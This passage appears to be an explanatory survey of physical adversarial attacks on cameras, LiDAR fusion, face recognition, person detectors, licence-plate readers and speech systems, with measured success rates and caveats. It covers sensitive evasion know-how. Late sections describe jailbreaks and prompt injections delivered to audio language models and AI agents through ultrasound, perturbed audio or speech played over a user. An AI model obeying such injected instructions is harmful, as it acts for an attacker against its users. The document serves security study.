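Many ordinary cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones preserve it in shadows. Merging assumes that the light stays the same across the exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, break that assumption with a pulsed lamp, whose flashes add more light to some exposures than to others.

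Extra light can then make the final picture darker. The merging software in commercial cameras is secret, but it may treat the flooded exposure as evidence of a bright scene and turn the whole picture down. To separate the effect of the pulses from that of a bright lamp, the researchers also tested steady light of matching brightness and flashes at random frequencies. The table gives the share of frames at least 80% darker under the attack than under each of these:

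| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, not merging exposures | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These comparisons make the attack look more powerful than it was. The Wyze camera's median brightness was 11.2 in the dark room with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under attack. The attacked picture was therefore much darker than the lamp-lit one, but only slightly darker than the one with no lamp. On the iPhone, the attack usually made the picture brighter than it was with no lamp.

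The Wyze camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared lighting in all ten attack trials, and never under steady light or random flashes. This shows that the timing of the light matters. The switching is weaker evidence of harm, since the camera might also turn on these lights in any dark room.

The attack needs darkness and a short distance. In simulation, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it changed the picture by less than about 8% even at the closest range. In tests on the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60.6 levels at 2 metres to 12.6 at 8 metres.

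Domeke and colleagues also placed the lamp 3 metres in front of a parked car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. A pedestrian instead became brighter and stood out more. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was empty and a red one when something blocked it, but it showed neither during the attack. This test compared the attack with the lamp switched off, so it can't show whether steady light would have done the same.

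The proposed defence checks each exposure before merging and discards one that doesn't fit the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, it caught the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. The test was easy because only the longest of the three exposures was corrupted. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per picture, longer than three frames of ordinary video last.

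### Does a second sensor help?

Combining sensors should make an attack harder, because each sensor has different weaknesses. If one attack fools the camera one time in ten and an independent attack fools the LiDAR one time in ten, both sensors are fooled together only one time in a hundred. A crude false obstacle in the point cloud also has no match in the camera image, so the system can reject it.

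An attacker can try to keep the LiDAR and camera in agreement. A camera shows an object's direction much more reliably than its distance, so a detected car could be anywhere in a wedge that widens outward from the lens. The frustum attack places false LiDAR points inside that wedge, where they are consistent with the camera image. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that this black-box attack compromised three LiDAR-only designs and three that combine LiDAR with a camera, and evaded three defences built to catch false LiDAR points.

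Shaped objects threaten combined systems more directly. In 2021, researchers attacked the camera and the LiDAR together, challenging the assumption that an attacker can't reach every sensor at once. A single object can attack both because its shape determines where laser pulses bounce back and how it looks in a photograph. The two failures are then not independent, so the one-in-a-hundred calculation no longer applies.

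Attacking one sensor is sometimes enough to fool a model that combines two. Bhupathiraju and colleagues added their effects to recorded thermal images, left the visible-light images unchanged, and tested two models that combine both kinds. False pedestrians left by calibration succeeded at most 56.4% and 69.7% of the time, respectively, less often than against thermal images alone. But reflections inside the lens succeeded up to 98.0% and 91.1% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the brightness of the reflections, which overwhelms the information from the visible image. One of the models is also designed to favour the thermal image, on the assumption that the visible one is poor at night or in bad weather.

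Other sensors cannot always compensate either. LiDAR loses range and accuracy in fog, which is when a thermal camera is most useful, and radar captures too little detail to identify many objects. Neither can reliably replace a camera for reading signs and traffic lights. Domeke and colleagues add that a corrupted video stream may trigger no fault warning, so a system could keep using it.

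## How are attacks fitted to face recognition and surveillance cameras?

People who want to evade a surveillance camera can rarely tamper with it, so they alter their vehicle or what they wear. Which changes work depends on the software behind the camera. Face recognition compares a face with stored faces, a person detector only reports that somebody is there, and a licence-plate reader finds a plate and then reads its characters.

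### How a system matches a face

A face recognition system finds the face in a picture, then rotates and resizes it to a standard position. A network turns the result into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training makes the lists similar for two photographs of one person and different for two people. The system then compares the new embedding u with a stored embedding v, often by their cosine similarity:

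similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system reports a match if the result exceeds a set threshold. A phone makes this comparison once, with its owner's face, while a camera with a watch list makes it for every face on the list.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals an attacker may have. Dodging means avoiding a match with the attacker's own stored face, and impersonation means producing a match with someone else's.

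Dodging is easier than impersonation. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and Alice's photographs score 0.8 against her own stored face and 0.1 against Bob's. To dodge, she has to lower the first score by a little over 0.3, and any change that moves her away from her own stored embedding helps. To impersonate Bob, she has to raise the second score by more than 0.4, which requires changes that move her towards his embedding. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and if an embedding has 128 numbers, fewer than one random direction in a hundred million lies within 60 degrees of Bob's. This is only a rough guide, because real faces aren't spread evenly over all directions.

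The threshold also trades one risk against the other. Raising it makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested both goals in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). Their first attacks, which were digital and could alter the whole face, always succeeded and changed each pixel by an average of only 1.7 brightness levels. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, so nobody could reproduce such a faint change on a real face.

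They therefore confined the perturbation to the front of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the picture, and let its colours change freely. A wearer's head moves and glasses slip, so they optimised each pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer, shifting and turning the simulated frames slightly at every step. They added the smoothness and printability penalties described earlier, printed the frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck them to real glasses.

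Three of the researchers wore the frames. The two target networks classified each face as one of a fixed list of people instead of comparing embeddings, so a dodge succeeded if the network identified the wearer as anyone else. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network also gave the target a set minimum probability.

| People the network knew | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a minimum probability |
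|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging succeeded 96% of the time on average and impersonation 68%, or 54% when a minimum probability was required. Impersonation success varied widely with the pairing of wearer and target. Wearer A, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in most photographs, while two other pairings worked about one time in six. Each wearer had only one randomly chosen target per network, so the results can't show whether the wearer or the target caused the variation.

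Wearer C's first attempt to dodge the smaller network failed in every photograph. He was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Larger frames raised his success rate to 80%, but they covered 10% of the picture and were easier to notice.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who had full access to both networks and took the photographs in a room without outside windows, from a fixed distance and with neutral expressions. Anyone looking at the photographs would still see the wearer's own face behind patterned glasses. Sharif and colleagues consider this an advantage because wearing glasses is normal, and someone the system fails to recognise can plausibly blame chance. The frames also leave a live face in view, whereas a system that checks for signs of life can often reject a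 mask or a photograph.

### Commercial face recognition

Sharif and colleagues also demonstrated impersonation on a commercial system without knowing its internals. Researchers have since tried stickers, hats, masks, projected light and infrared lamps. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024, some of which tested attacks on commercial services such as Face++ and Microsoft Azure, and on face unlock on phones such as the iPhone 11 and Samsung Galaxy S10.

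The survey nevertheless finds that most attacks target classic research models, and it lists transferring attacks to confidential commercial systems as an unsolved problem. The high success rates for eyeglass frames are therefore weak evidence of how well they would work against a current phone or police system.

### From a board to a shirt

A person detector works at an earlier stage than face recognition. If it misses someone, a system that relies on it cannot recognise or follow that person. In 2019, Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium made a hiding attack against person detectors, a colourful printed patch that a person could hang around the neck, according to Futurism.

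Sharif and colleagues fitted each pair of frames to one wearer, but a patch for a person detector should work on anyone. Unlike stop signs, which look much alike, people differ in build, clothing and posture, so Thys and colleagues optimised their pattern on photographs of many different people. Because the printed board stays flat, the software could simulate it just by resizing it, rotating it and varying its brightness.

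Cloth stretches and folds, which moves parts of the pattern relative to one another. In 2020, Xu and colleagues added this movement to the simulation with a thin plate spline, a formula that smoothly bends a flat picture so that chosen points move to where the folds would carry them. Their printed T-shirt fooled the detector YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames, compared with 18% for the best earlier method.

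A pattern on the chest also goes out of view when the wearer turns. In 2022, Hu and colleagues covered whole garments with a repeating texture, so that a camera records part of it from any angle. Each visible piece has to work on its own, because the attacker can't predict which piece the camera will record. Attacks on heat cameras need different materials, such as the insulation in the coat described above.

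Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front of a camera that ran YOLO and displayed a box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held up a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes, and came back when he took the shirt away. The conditions were easy. The artist Simon Weckert had optimised the pattern against YOLO on his own camera. Koebler also held the shirt in front of him, so this was closer to a test of a flat board than of clothing on a moving body.

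Weckert designed the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin subway stop. The police won't say which software those cameras use, so Weckert says he can't claim the shirt works on them.

### Why one missed frame may not matter

A surveillance system usually has a tracker, which links detections from successive frames into a path. The driving software in the stop-sign tests has one too, as does a drone that follows a person. This is why *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* recommends judging attacks over time and on the whole system.

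The T-shirt's success rate per frame doesn't show how well it hides its wearer from a tracker. Suppose the wearer takes ten seconds to walk past a camera that analyses ten frames a second, and the shirt fools the detector in 57 of the 100 frames. If those frames are scattered, a tracker can use the 43 detections to fill the gaps and record an unbroken path. If they are consecutive, the wearer may cross half the scene unrecorded.

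Counting the frames in which a detector misses someone can also understate an attack. If an attack makes the tracker swap two people's identities as they cross paths, the detector still finds both people in every frame, so the attack counts as a complete failure. But the system's record now shows each person walking where the other went. The review describes such lasting identity errors as potentially more serious than a brief disappearance, and it cites PapMOT, a 2024 attack that used a printed patch against software tracking several people at once. Other attacks make the system detect people who aren't there, which can overwhelm an operator.

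The review arranges tests in five stages:

1. digital tests on one model, scored frame by frame
2. printed or worn patterns in a laboratory, at short range
3. changes in distance, camera and image processing
4. success over many frames, including the effect on tracking and identity
5. visible and thermal cameras together, and attacks that the wearer can switch on at will

Most papers cover only the early stages. In the demonstration that Koebler describes, Weckert's shirt reached the second stage. Switching a pattern on and off matters because a system can pass every test while the pattern is off and fail once the wearer turns it on. The same reasoning suggests two defences. A tracker can flag a path that ends mid-scene, and a system with two kinds of camera can flag a person who appears in only one of them. The review reports no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show how many published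 attacks would fail the later stages.

### A printed rim around a licence plate

A licence-plate reader usually has two models. The first draws a box around the plate in the picture, and the second reads the characters inside the box. Earlier attacks put marks or light on the plate itself, which many places forbid.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, left the plate untouched. They printed a pattern on a poster and mounted it behind the plate, so that only a wide border showed. They argue from Texas law and court decisions that this is legal there, though no court has ruled on their rim.

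Because the border never covers the characters, it has to affect the plate reader indirectly. The researchers optimised it partly to make the first model draw its box too large, so that the image passed to the second model includes the border, whose shapes can interfere with the characters. They also worked out the camera's angle from the corners of the plate in each training photograph and tilted the simulated border to match. The finished patterns contained large shapes resembling letters.

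They made one rim to prevent correct readings and another to make the reader output a chosen number, which differed from the real one by only two characters. Their target was fast-alpr, an open-source reader to which they had full access. They photographed the car from many positions, mostly between 5 and 50 feet away:

| Test | Fall in correct readings (first rim) | Readings of the chosen number (second rim) |
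|---|---|---|
| Rim pasted into photographs | 72.5% | 15.9% |
| Printed rim, all conditions | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Printed rim, best light | 60.0% (full sun) | 17.8% (dusk) |

The drops are relative to the reader's performance on the bare plate. If the reader got 80 of 100 photographs right without the rim, a 60% drop would mean it got 32 right with the rim.

In night photographs taken with a flash, the first rim backfired and raised the number of correct readings by 35%. A licence plate reflects the flash and becomes very bright, while the paper rim stays dark. The researchers think that the reader's main problem in these photographs was finding the plate, and that the rim helped. The rim could also help readers that light plates with their own flash. The researchers suggest that a reflective rim might work better as an attack, but they did not make one.

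Leaving the plate clear seems to have made the attack much less effective. In an earlier study, Zha and colleagues shone spots of light onto the plate and made a reader output a chosen number 91.4% of the time. The comparison is loose because the readers and conditions differed.

A camera also gets several chances to read a passing car's plate, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy scored each photograph separately. A plate reader that combines several frames might recover the right number even in full sun. The researchers chose not to test the rim on commercial readers, to avoid enabling real harm.

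The attack's low cost is more concerning than its success rate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy spent less than $100, trained on 240 photographs, and used the AI models ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to write all the code. The two techniques that mattered most, the tilting and the smoothness penalty, also came from the models. Without the tilting, the plate reader identified about twice as many plates correctly.

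A person looking at the same photographs could read the plate, because nothing covers it, and would probably notice the rim, which the researchers say looks very unnatural. An officer who compared the photograph with the software's output would catch the error at once.

### The patterned car

Defeating the plate reader may not hide the car, because cameras from the American company Flock can reportedly find a car without a licence plate (Carter, 2026, *Flock's 80,000 AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras Can Find Your Car*). A project called noRecognition instead tried to stop a Flock camera from detecting the vehicle at all.

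Bill Swearingen, the project's founder, presented it in August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. He had worked with the video producers Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drive it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

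The video, which Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) described in September, shows a more limited result:

| Car | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | The camera detected a vehicle, with over 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the body | The camera still detected it, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect |
| Pattern on the body and windows | The camera did not trigger |

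The camera therefore missed the car only after the team had covered windows that a driver needs to see through. Covering them added more of the pattern and hid the glass, one of the features that make a car look like a car. A plain wrap over the same area would have separated these two effects, but Carscoops doesn't mention such a test. It also doesn't report how many passes succeeded.

Several other figures come only from Swearingen. He says that a Flock camera saves no picture when its confidence is below 75%, and that the patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, some of which he links to products from Flock, the body-camera maker Axon and the face-search company Clearview AI. He also cites about 31 million tests, but Fast Company Middle East (2026) describes them as digital, so they leave out the effects of printing, distance and light. noRecognition is also a crowdfunded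 clothing brand, so its founder has a commercial interest in the result.

If the 75% figure is right, the last test was a system-level success on that camera, because no picture of the car would exist for anyone to search. A camera that records continuously would still have footage of the car, and a person watching that footage would see a brightly patterned Toyota with covered windows. Carscoops remarks that it would be easy to pick out from a million others.

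### Doubts about adversarial clothing

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater" and says that nobody has reason to trust it without serious testing. Even a garment that passes a test may stop working after an update to the recognition software.

Koebler notes that many older anti-surveillance designs no longer work because the software has improved. Weckert expects his own shirts to stop working too, and plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. He also intends the shirts as a protest and a way to teach people about surveillance, which they can do even if they don't fool a camera.

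Someone who relies on the shirt to stay hidden takes a larger risk. The pattern affects only the software, so a guard watching the screen still sees the wearer, and a flowery shirt is easy to describe and look for. The wearer also can't tell when the pattern has failed, because the camera gives no sign that it has detected anyone. If the operator keeps the footage, a newer detector that the pattern doesn't fool could find the wearer in it years later.

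## How are speech systems attacked through the air?

A speech recogniser turns sound into text. An attacker usually wants it to output a chosen command while people nearby hear only music or ordinary talk. Sound travels round corners, whereas a patterned shirt has to face the camera. One broadcast can also reach many microphones at once, as Yakura and Sakuma (2018) point out in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. Speech is harder to attack in one way, because the attacker has to make the recogniser output a whole sentence instead of one label.

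### From sound wave to transcript

Much of the early research attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that works in four steps:

1. It receives the sound as a waveform, a list of 16,000 measurements per second.
2. It cuts the waveform into 50 frames per second and computes each frame's spectrum, which records how much energy the frame has at each frequency. It then rescales the spectrum to match human hearing.
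3. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier frames, gives every frame a probability for each letter, for a space and for a "blank".
4. A decoder merges repeated letters, deletes the blanks and outputs the most probable text.

For example, the frame labels a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". Many sequences of labels produce the same phrase, so the phrase's probability is a sum over all of them:

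Pr(phrase) = Σ_π Π_i Pr(frame i has label π_i)

Here π runs over every sequence that reduces to the phrase.

The attacker therefore has to control timing as well as content. To get "open the door" from a two-second clip, the attacker has to make 100 frames spell 13 characters in the right order, with a blank between the two o's of "door". Changing one frame also affects how the network processes later ones. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a review of attacks on voice systems, explains that the attacker must consider all the time steps together, which makes the optimisation harder.

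Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of timing in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that predicts speech sounds and then searches for the likeliest words. When they spread the target phrase evenly over the clip, Kaldi's word error rate, measured against that phrase, was 64.3%. When they first computed the placement that best fitted the existing sound, the error rate fell to 36.4% and there was less audible noise. Errors rose when they inserted more than about four speech sounds per second.

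### Perfect success on files

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcriptions for each. With full access to DeepSpeech, they produced the exact target every time. They measured the perturbation's peak in decibels relative to the recording's peak:

| Goal | Average level of the perturbation | Peak, as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
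| Turn speech into a chosen sentence | −31 dB | about 3% |
| Turn classical music into a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Produce 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | about 13% |
| Make speech transcribe as silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Longer recordings were easier to attack, partly because silencing speech takes the smallest change. The attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target transcript and build it from the rest. The one-step gradient method, which works well on images, could cause misspellings but couldn't produce a sentence the attacker chose.

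None of these examples worked when played aloud. A room distorts sound in more ways than random noise or MP3 compression does, and even faint noise, too weak to disturb ordinary transcription, made the examples fail. Carlini and Wagner could make an example withstand such noise by raising the perturbation by about 10 dB, which roughly triples its amplitude. Withstanding MP3 compression took an increase of about 15 dB.

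### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A perturbation's peak amplitude doesn't reliably predict whether people will hear it, because a loud tone makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners are unlikely to hear, and Schönherr and colleagues used the same hearing thresholds to decide where to put their perturbation. The attack succeeded on up to 98% of files. In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners had the same error rate on the altered speech as on the originals (12.6%), and none of them picked out the hidden text.

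Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, wrote masking into the loss that the attacker minimises:

L_net(f(x + δ), y*) + α · average over k of max( p_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0 )

The first term is low when the recogniser outputs the target sentence y*. In the second, p_δ(k) is the loudness of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ_x(k) is the loudness below which the recording x masks the perturbation. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, the penalty there is 0 for a perturbation of 35 dB and 3 for one of 43 dB. The weight α balances the two terms.

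This attack succeeded on all 1,000 files against Lingvo, a more modern recogniser. Listeners reported noise in 23% of its altered clips, compared with 19% of the clean ones and 66% of those made by Carlini and Wagner's method. But neither attack ever succeeded in simulated rooms.

### Modelling the room

When a loudspeaker plays the altered recording, the microphone receives

h * (x + δ) + n

where n is background noise and h is the room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a single click. The asterisk stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the sound.

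A single echo is enough to disrupt a balanced perturbation. Suppose the echo arrives 10 milliseconds after the direct sound, at half its amplitude. A 1,000 Hz tone completes ten cycles in that time, so the echo reinforces it and the microphone records 1.5 times the original amplitude. A 1,050 Hz tone completes ten and a half cycles, so the echo partly cancels it and the microphone records half the original amplitude. Moving the loudspeaker changes which frequencies the echo amplifies or weakens.

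The attacker doesn't know h in advance and so minimises the average loss over many rooms, which is expectation over transformation applied to sound:

minimise over δ the average, over h and n, of L_net( f( h * (x + δ) + n ), y* )

Playback also shifts the recording in time, so the recogniser's frames begin at different points than the attacker planned. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) therefore adds a random delay to each simulated echo.

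Yakura and Sakuma used 615 impulse responses, added random noise, and confined the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz, a range that loudspeakers play and microphones record well. They hid each of three short phrases, such as "open the door", in each of two four-second music clips. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, DeepSpeech transcribed the hidden phrase in all ten plays of each of the six combinations. The same clips also worked over FM radio.

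These perfect scores are partly a result of selection. The researchers played 500 intermediate versions of each clip and reported the least noisy one that never failed, so a new series of plays might succeed less often. The noise also varied widely between clips, from about 1/22 of the music's power to about equal power. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, though none heard the phrase.

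Hiding "hello world" in a Bach cello suite took a perturbation 2.6 times as powerful as the music when the attack did not model echoes. Modelling them allowed a perturbation about 8.5 times less powerful than the music.

### Quiet or robust

A masked perturbation has to stay below a hearing threshold at every frequency. A perturbation that survives many rooms generally has to be stronger, because each room weakens different parts of it. Qin and colleagues measured the conflict directly, using simulated rooms:

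| Attack | Exact target sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 0% | 23% |
| Room averaging only | 63% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 83% |

The first row comes from a separate listening test in which people were more likely to hear noise in clean clips (19%, against 6% in the test for the other rows), so the contrast between the rows is, if anything, understated. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples did not fully work in real rooms.

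Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) tested attacks in real rooms in *Imperio*, again with Kaldi. In a laboratory with short echoes, 5 of 20 examples produced the exact target without masking, and none did with it. Using a longer model of the echoes raised the masked result to 2 of 20 but added noise. In ordinary rooms, one or two of 20 unmasked examples succeeded. One example worked with the loudspeaker outside an office and the door open, so an attacker doesn't need a clear line to the microphone. These rates are low, but an attacker can prepare many examples, test them and keep the best.

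In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) claimed to have made examples that were "virtually imperceptible" and worked over a loudspeaker. According to *Imperio*, they tested them only in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, still describes over-the-air attacks as typically audible.

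### Why speech attacks rarely transfer

All these attackers had full access to the recogniser. An attacker without it could use a surrogate model, but Abdullah and colleagues found that this almost never works for speech. They trained copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting values. They made 17,243 adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's method and 239,968 with PGD, each aimed at a set phrase. None produced its target phrase on another copy. Giving the copies identical starting values did not help, because tiny variations in how graphics processors ran the training still led to different models.

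Some examples did transfer when the target was close to the model's original transcription. When the target was the model's second-ranked transcription, 6.5% of faint examples and 40% of strong ones transferred. With the third-ranked transcription, 3% and 31% transferred.

The strict definition of success partly explains this. If each of the 13 characters in "open the door" transferred independently 80% of the time, the full phrase would transfer only 5.5% of the time. But *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the attack also contributed, because its examples fitted one copy of DeepSpeech too closely.

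Whether targeted examples transfer between models also depends on the type of recogniser. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) showed that they do transfer between models such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which first learn from unlabelled speech, and identified this form of training as the main cause. Poor transfer is therefore not a dependable defence for newer systems.

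### Tests on commercial assistants

Researchers have found ways around the poor transfer of attacks between speech systems. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) hid commands in songs by combining a large surrogate model with a small one trained on the target's answers. They reported success against Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri and Cortana. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reached a 100% success rate against commercial transcription services using only their final text. A second version of the attack, made without querying the target, fooled five voice assistants over the air 52% of the time on average.

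Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) later rebuilt several attacks for *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* and got much worse results over the air:

| Attack | Google's service, from a file | Google Home | Siri | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled speech ("hidden commands") | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| *Devil's Whisper* | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
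| SMACK, which alters rhythm and intonation | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

To check whether the music was drowning out the *Devil's Whisper* commands, the researchers mixed plainly spoken commands into the same songs at the same power, and the assistants recognised all of them. The researchers suspect that the devices' audio processing removes the hidden perturbation. SMACK did better because it adds no noise, but it can only produce text that sounds like the original, such as "an iPhone is coming" from "typhoon is coming".

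Ten failures don't rule out a modest success rate, and a newer attack did better. *ALIF* (2024) tested seven commands with several loudspeakers. With the best loudspeaker 15 centimetres away, six commands worked on an Echo and all seven worked on Cortana. From 2 metres, one worked on the Echo and four on Cortana.

Undisguised spoken commands work from much further away than hidden ones. In *BarrierBypass* (2023), the most effective voices, at the louder of two volumes, had 100% success against an Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini at up to 2 metres and 80% at 4 metres. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain why hidden commands fail at 2 metres. An attacker who knows that nobody is home has little reason to hide the command.

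### Commands above the range of hearing

Ultrasonic attacks avoid the trade-off between quietness and robustness by exploiting distortion in the microphone. A microphone's output is mostly proportional to air pressure, but it also depends slightly on the square of the pressure, which mixes frequencies. For instance, two inaudible tones at 25,000 and 26,000 Hz leave a 1,000 Hz tone in the recording. An attacker can combine ultrasonic frequencies so that the microphone records speech that people in the room cannot hear.

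The recogniser then transcribes the recording correctly, so the fault lies in the capture pipeline, as it does when a false laser pulse fools a LiDAR. Schönherr and colleagues noted in 2018 that the attacker has to tailor the signal to a particular microphone and that it may fail on another.

*Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports an attack that depends less on the device. It uses near-ultrasonic sound to deliver jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The attack worked on three recording devices, and one of its success scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.70 when the sound source moved 90 degrees from straight ahead. It exploits the microphone through the sound and the language model through the wording.

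### Large recognisers and models that listen

Spoiling a transcript is easier than making the recogniser output a chosen sentence. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) played 100 altered utterances to a phone indoors. The recogniser's word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean recordings played the same way, so playback itself caused little of the damage. The test kept the volume, room and distance fixed.

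People can use the same effect to protect their privacy. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) adds perturbations to stop software from transcribing a person's speech. Over the air, this worked 73% of the time against Google Assistant and 93% against Siri, but against Alexa, at 10 to 20 centimetres, it worked in only four or five attempts out of ten.

Audio language models respond to sound, often without producing a transcript first. The attacker no longer needs an exact sentence, only a response that serves the purpose. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) computed one perturbation for the encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers, without access to the language model. The perturbation steered Qwen2-Audio towards chosen outputs across different recordings and speakers. Products that share a public encoder could share this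 weakness, although the experiments covered only one model.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model processes. Here the attacker controls a piece of audio but not what the user asks about it. The method trains the perturbation on many different user requests and pushes the model's attention towards the altered audio. The attack also worked on requests not used in training. Some audio-language models convert sound into discrete units, which blocks the gradient, so the method estimates the gradient by sampling.

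Room acoustics still weaken such attacks. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested eight audio language models from 1, 2 and 3 metres, and success fell with distance. Without room modelling, even attacks with a larger perturbation budget did not survive playback, and one earlier attack's success rate dropped to zero. A spoken jailbreak that relied on wording alone worked nearly as well through the air as through a direct upload, because it had no perturbation for playback to distort.

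An attacker can also talk over the user. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) played spoken instructions at the same time as a user's harmless speech, and AI agents could still pick them up from 2 to 5 metres away, though less reliably at longer distances and wider angles. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), by Seth, Kumar and colleagues, the inserted speech described events that had not happened. Combined with misleading questions about absent sounds, this speech fooled Audio Flamingo 3 in 95% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 80%. Extra training reduced the success rate by up to 49%. Attackers have much less need for masking and room modelling when plain speech can mislead the model, but people nearby may hear the speech.

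### Proving who is speaking

Speaker verification checks whose voice is in a recording, regardless of the words spoken. Like face recognition, it compares an embedding with a stored one and accepts a close match. Attacks transfer poorly between models here too, even when any wrong answer counts as success. In *AS2T* (2022), examples made for a model called ECAPA reduced its accuracy by 99.9 percentage points, but reduced that of 13 other models by only 1 to 29 points.

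Wang and colleagues tested FakeBob, an attack that makes one person's voice match another's. It fooled the models it was made for in ten out of ten attempts, but never fooled Google's assistant, Siri or Samsung's Bixby over the air. One likely reason is that the noise that might get FakeBob past the voice check also stops the assistant from waking. FakeBob needed noise about as strong as the speech. When the researchers played genuine wake-up phrases with noise at only about a third of the speech's power, Siri responded to 20% and Bixby to none.

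*Pushing the Practicality of Black-Box Audio Attacks against Speaker Recognition Models* found commercial devices more vulnerable, with over-the-air success rates of 48% to 58% on Apple's HomePod, the Echo and Google Home.

A cloned voice avoids the noise problem, but in tests by Wang and colleagues, clones made from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby. The best cloning service needed more than 20 samples and still failed at least half the time. Both assistants check a fixed phrase, so a clone may have to copy how the owner says it as well as the owner's voice.

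The usual reply to all these attacks is a liveness check, which looks for signs that a sound came from a loudspeaker instead of a mouth. Wang and colleagues tested one called Void:

| Sound | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Live person | 77% |
| Plain recording | 26% |
| SMACK | 20% |
| Cloned voice | 18% |
| FakeBob or *Devil's Whisper* | 0% |

Void blocked all the noisy attacks but also rejected almost a quarter of real speakers, and the attackers did not try to adapt to it. Cleaning the audio is a weaker alternative. Lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it stopped FakeBob ten times out of ten in audio files but seven times out of ten over the air, where the perturbation was stronger.

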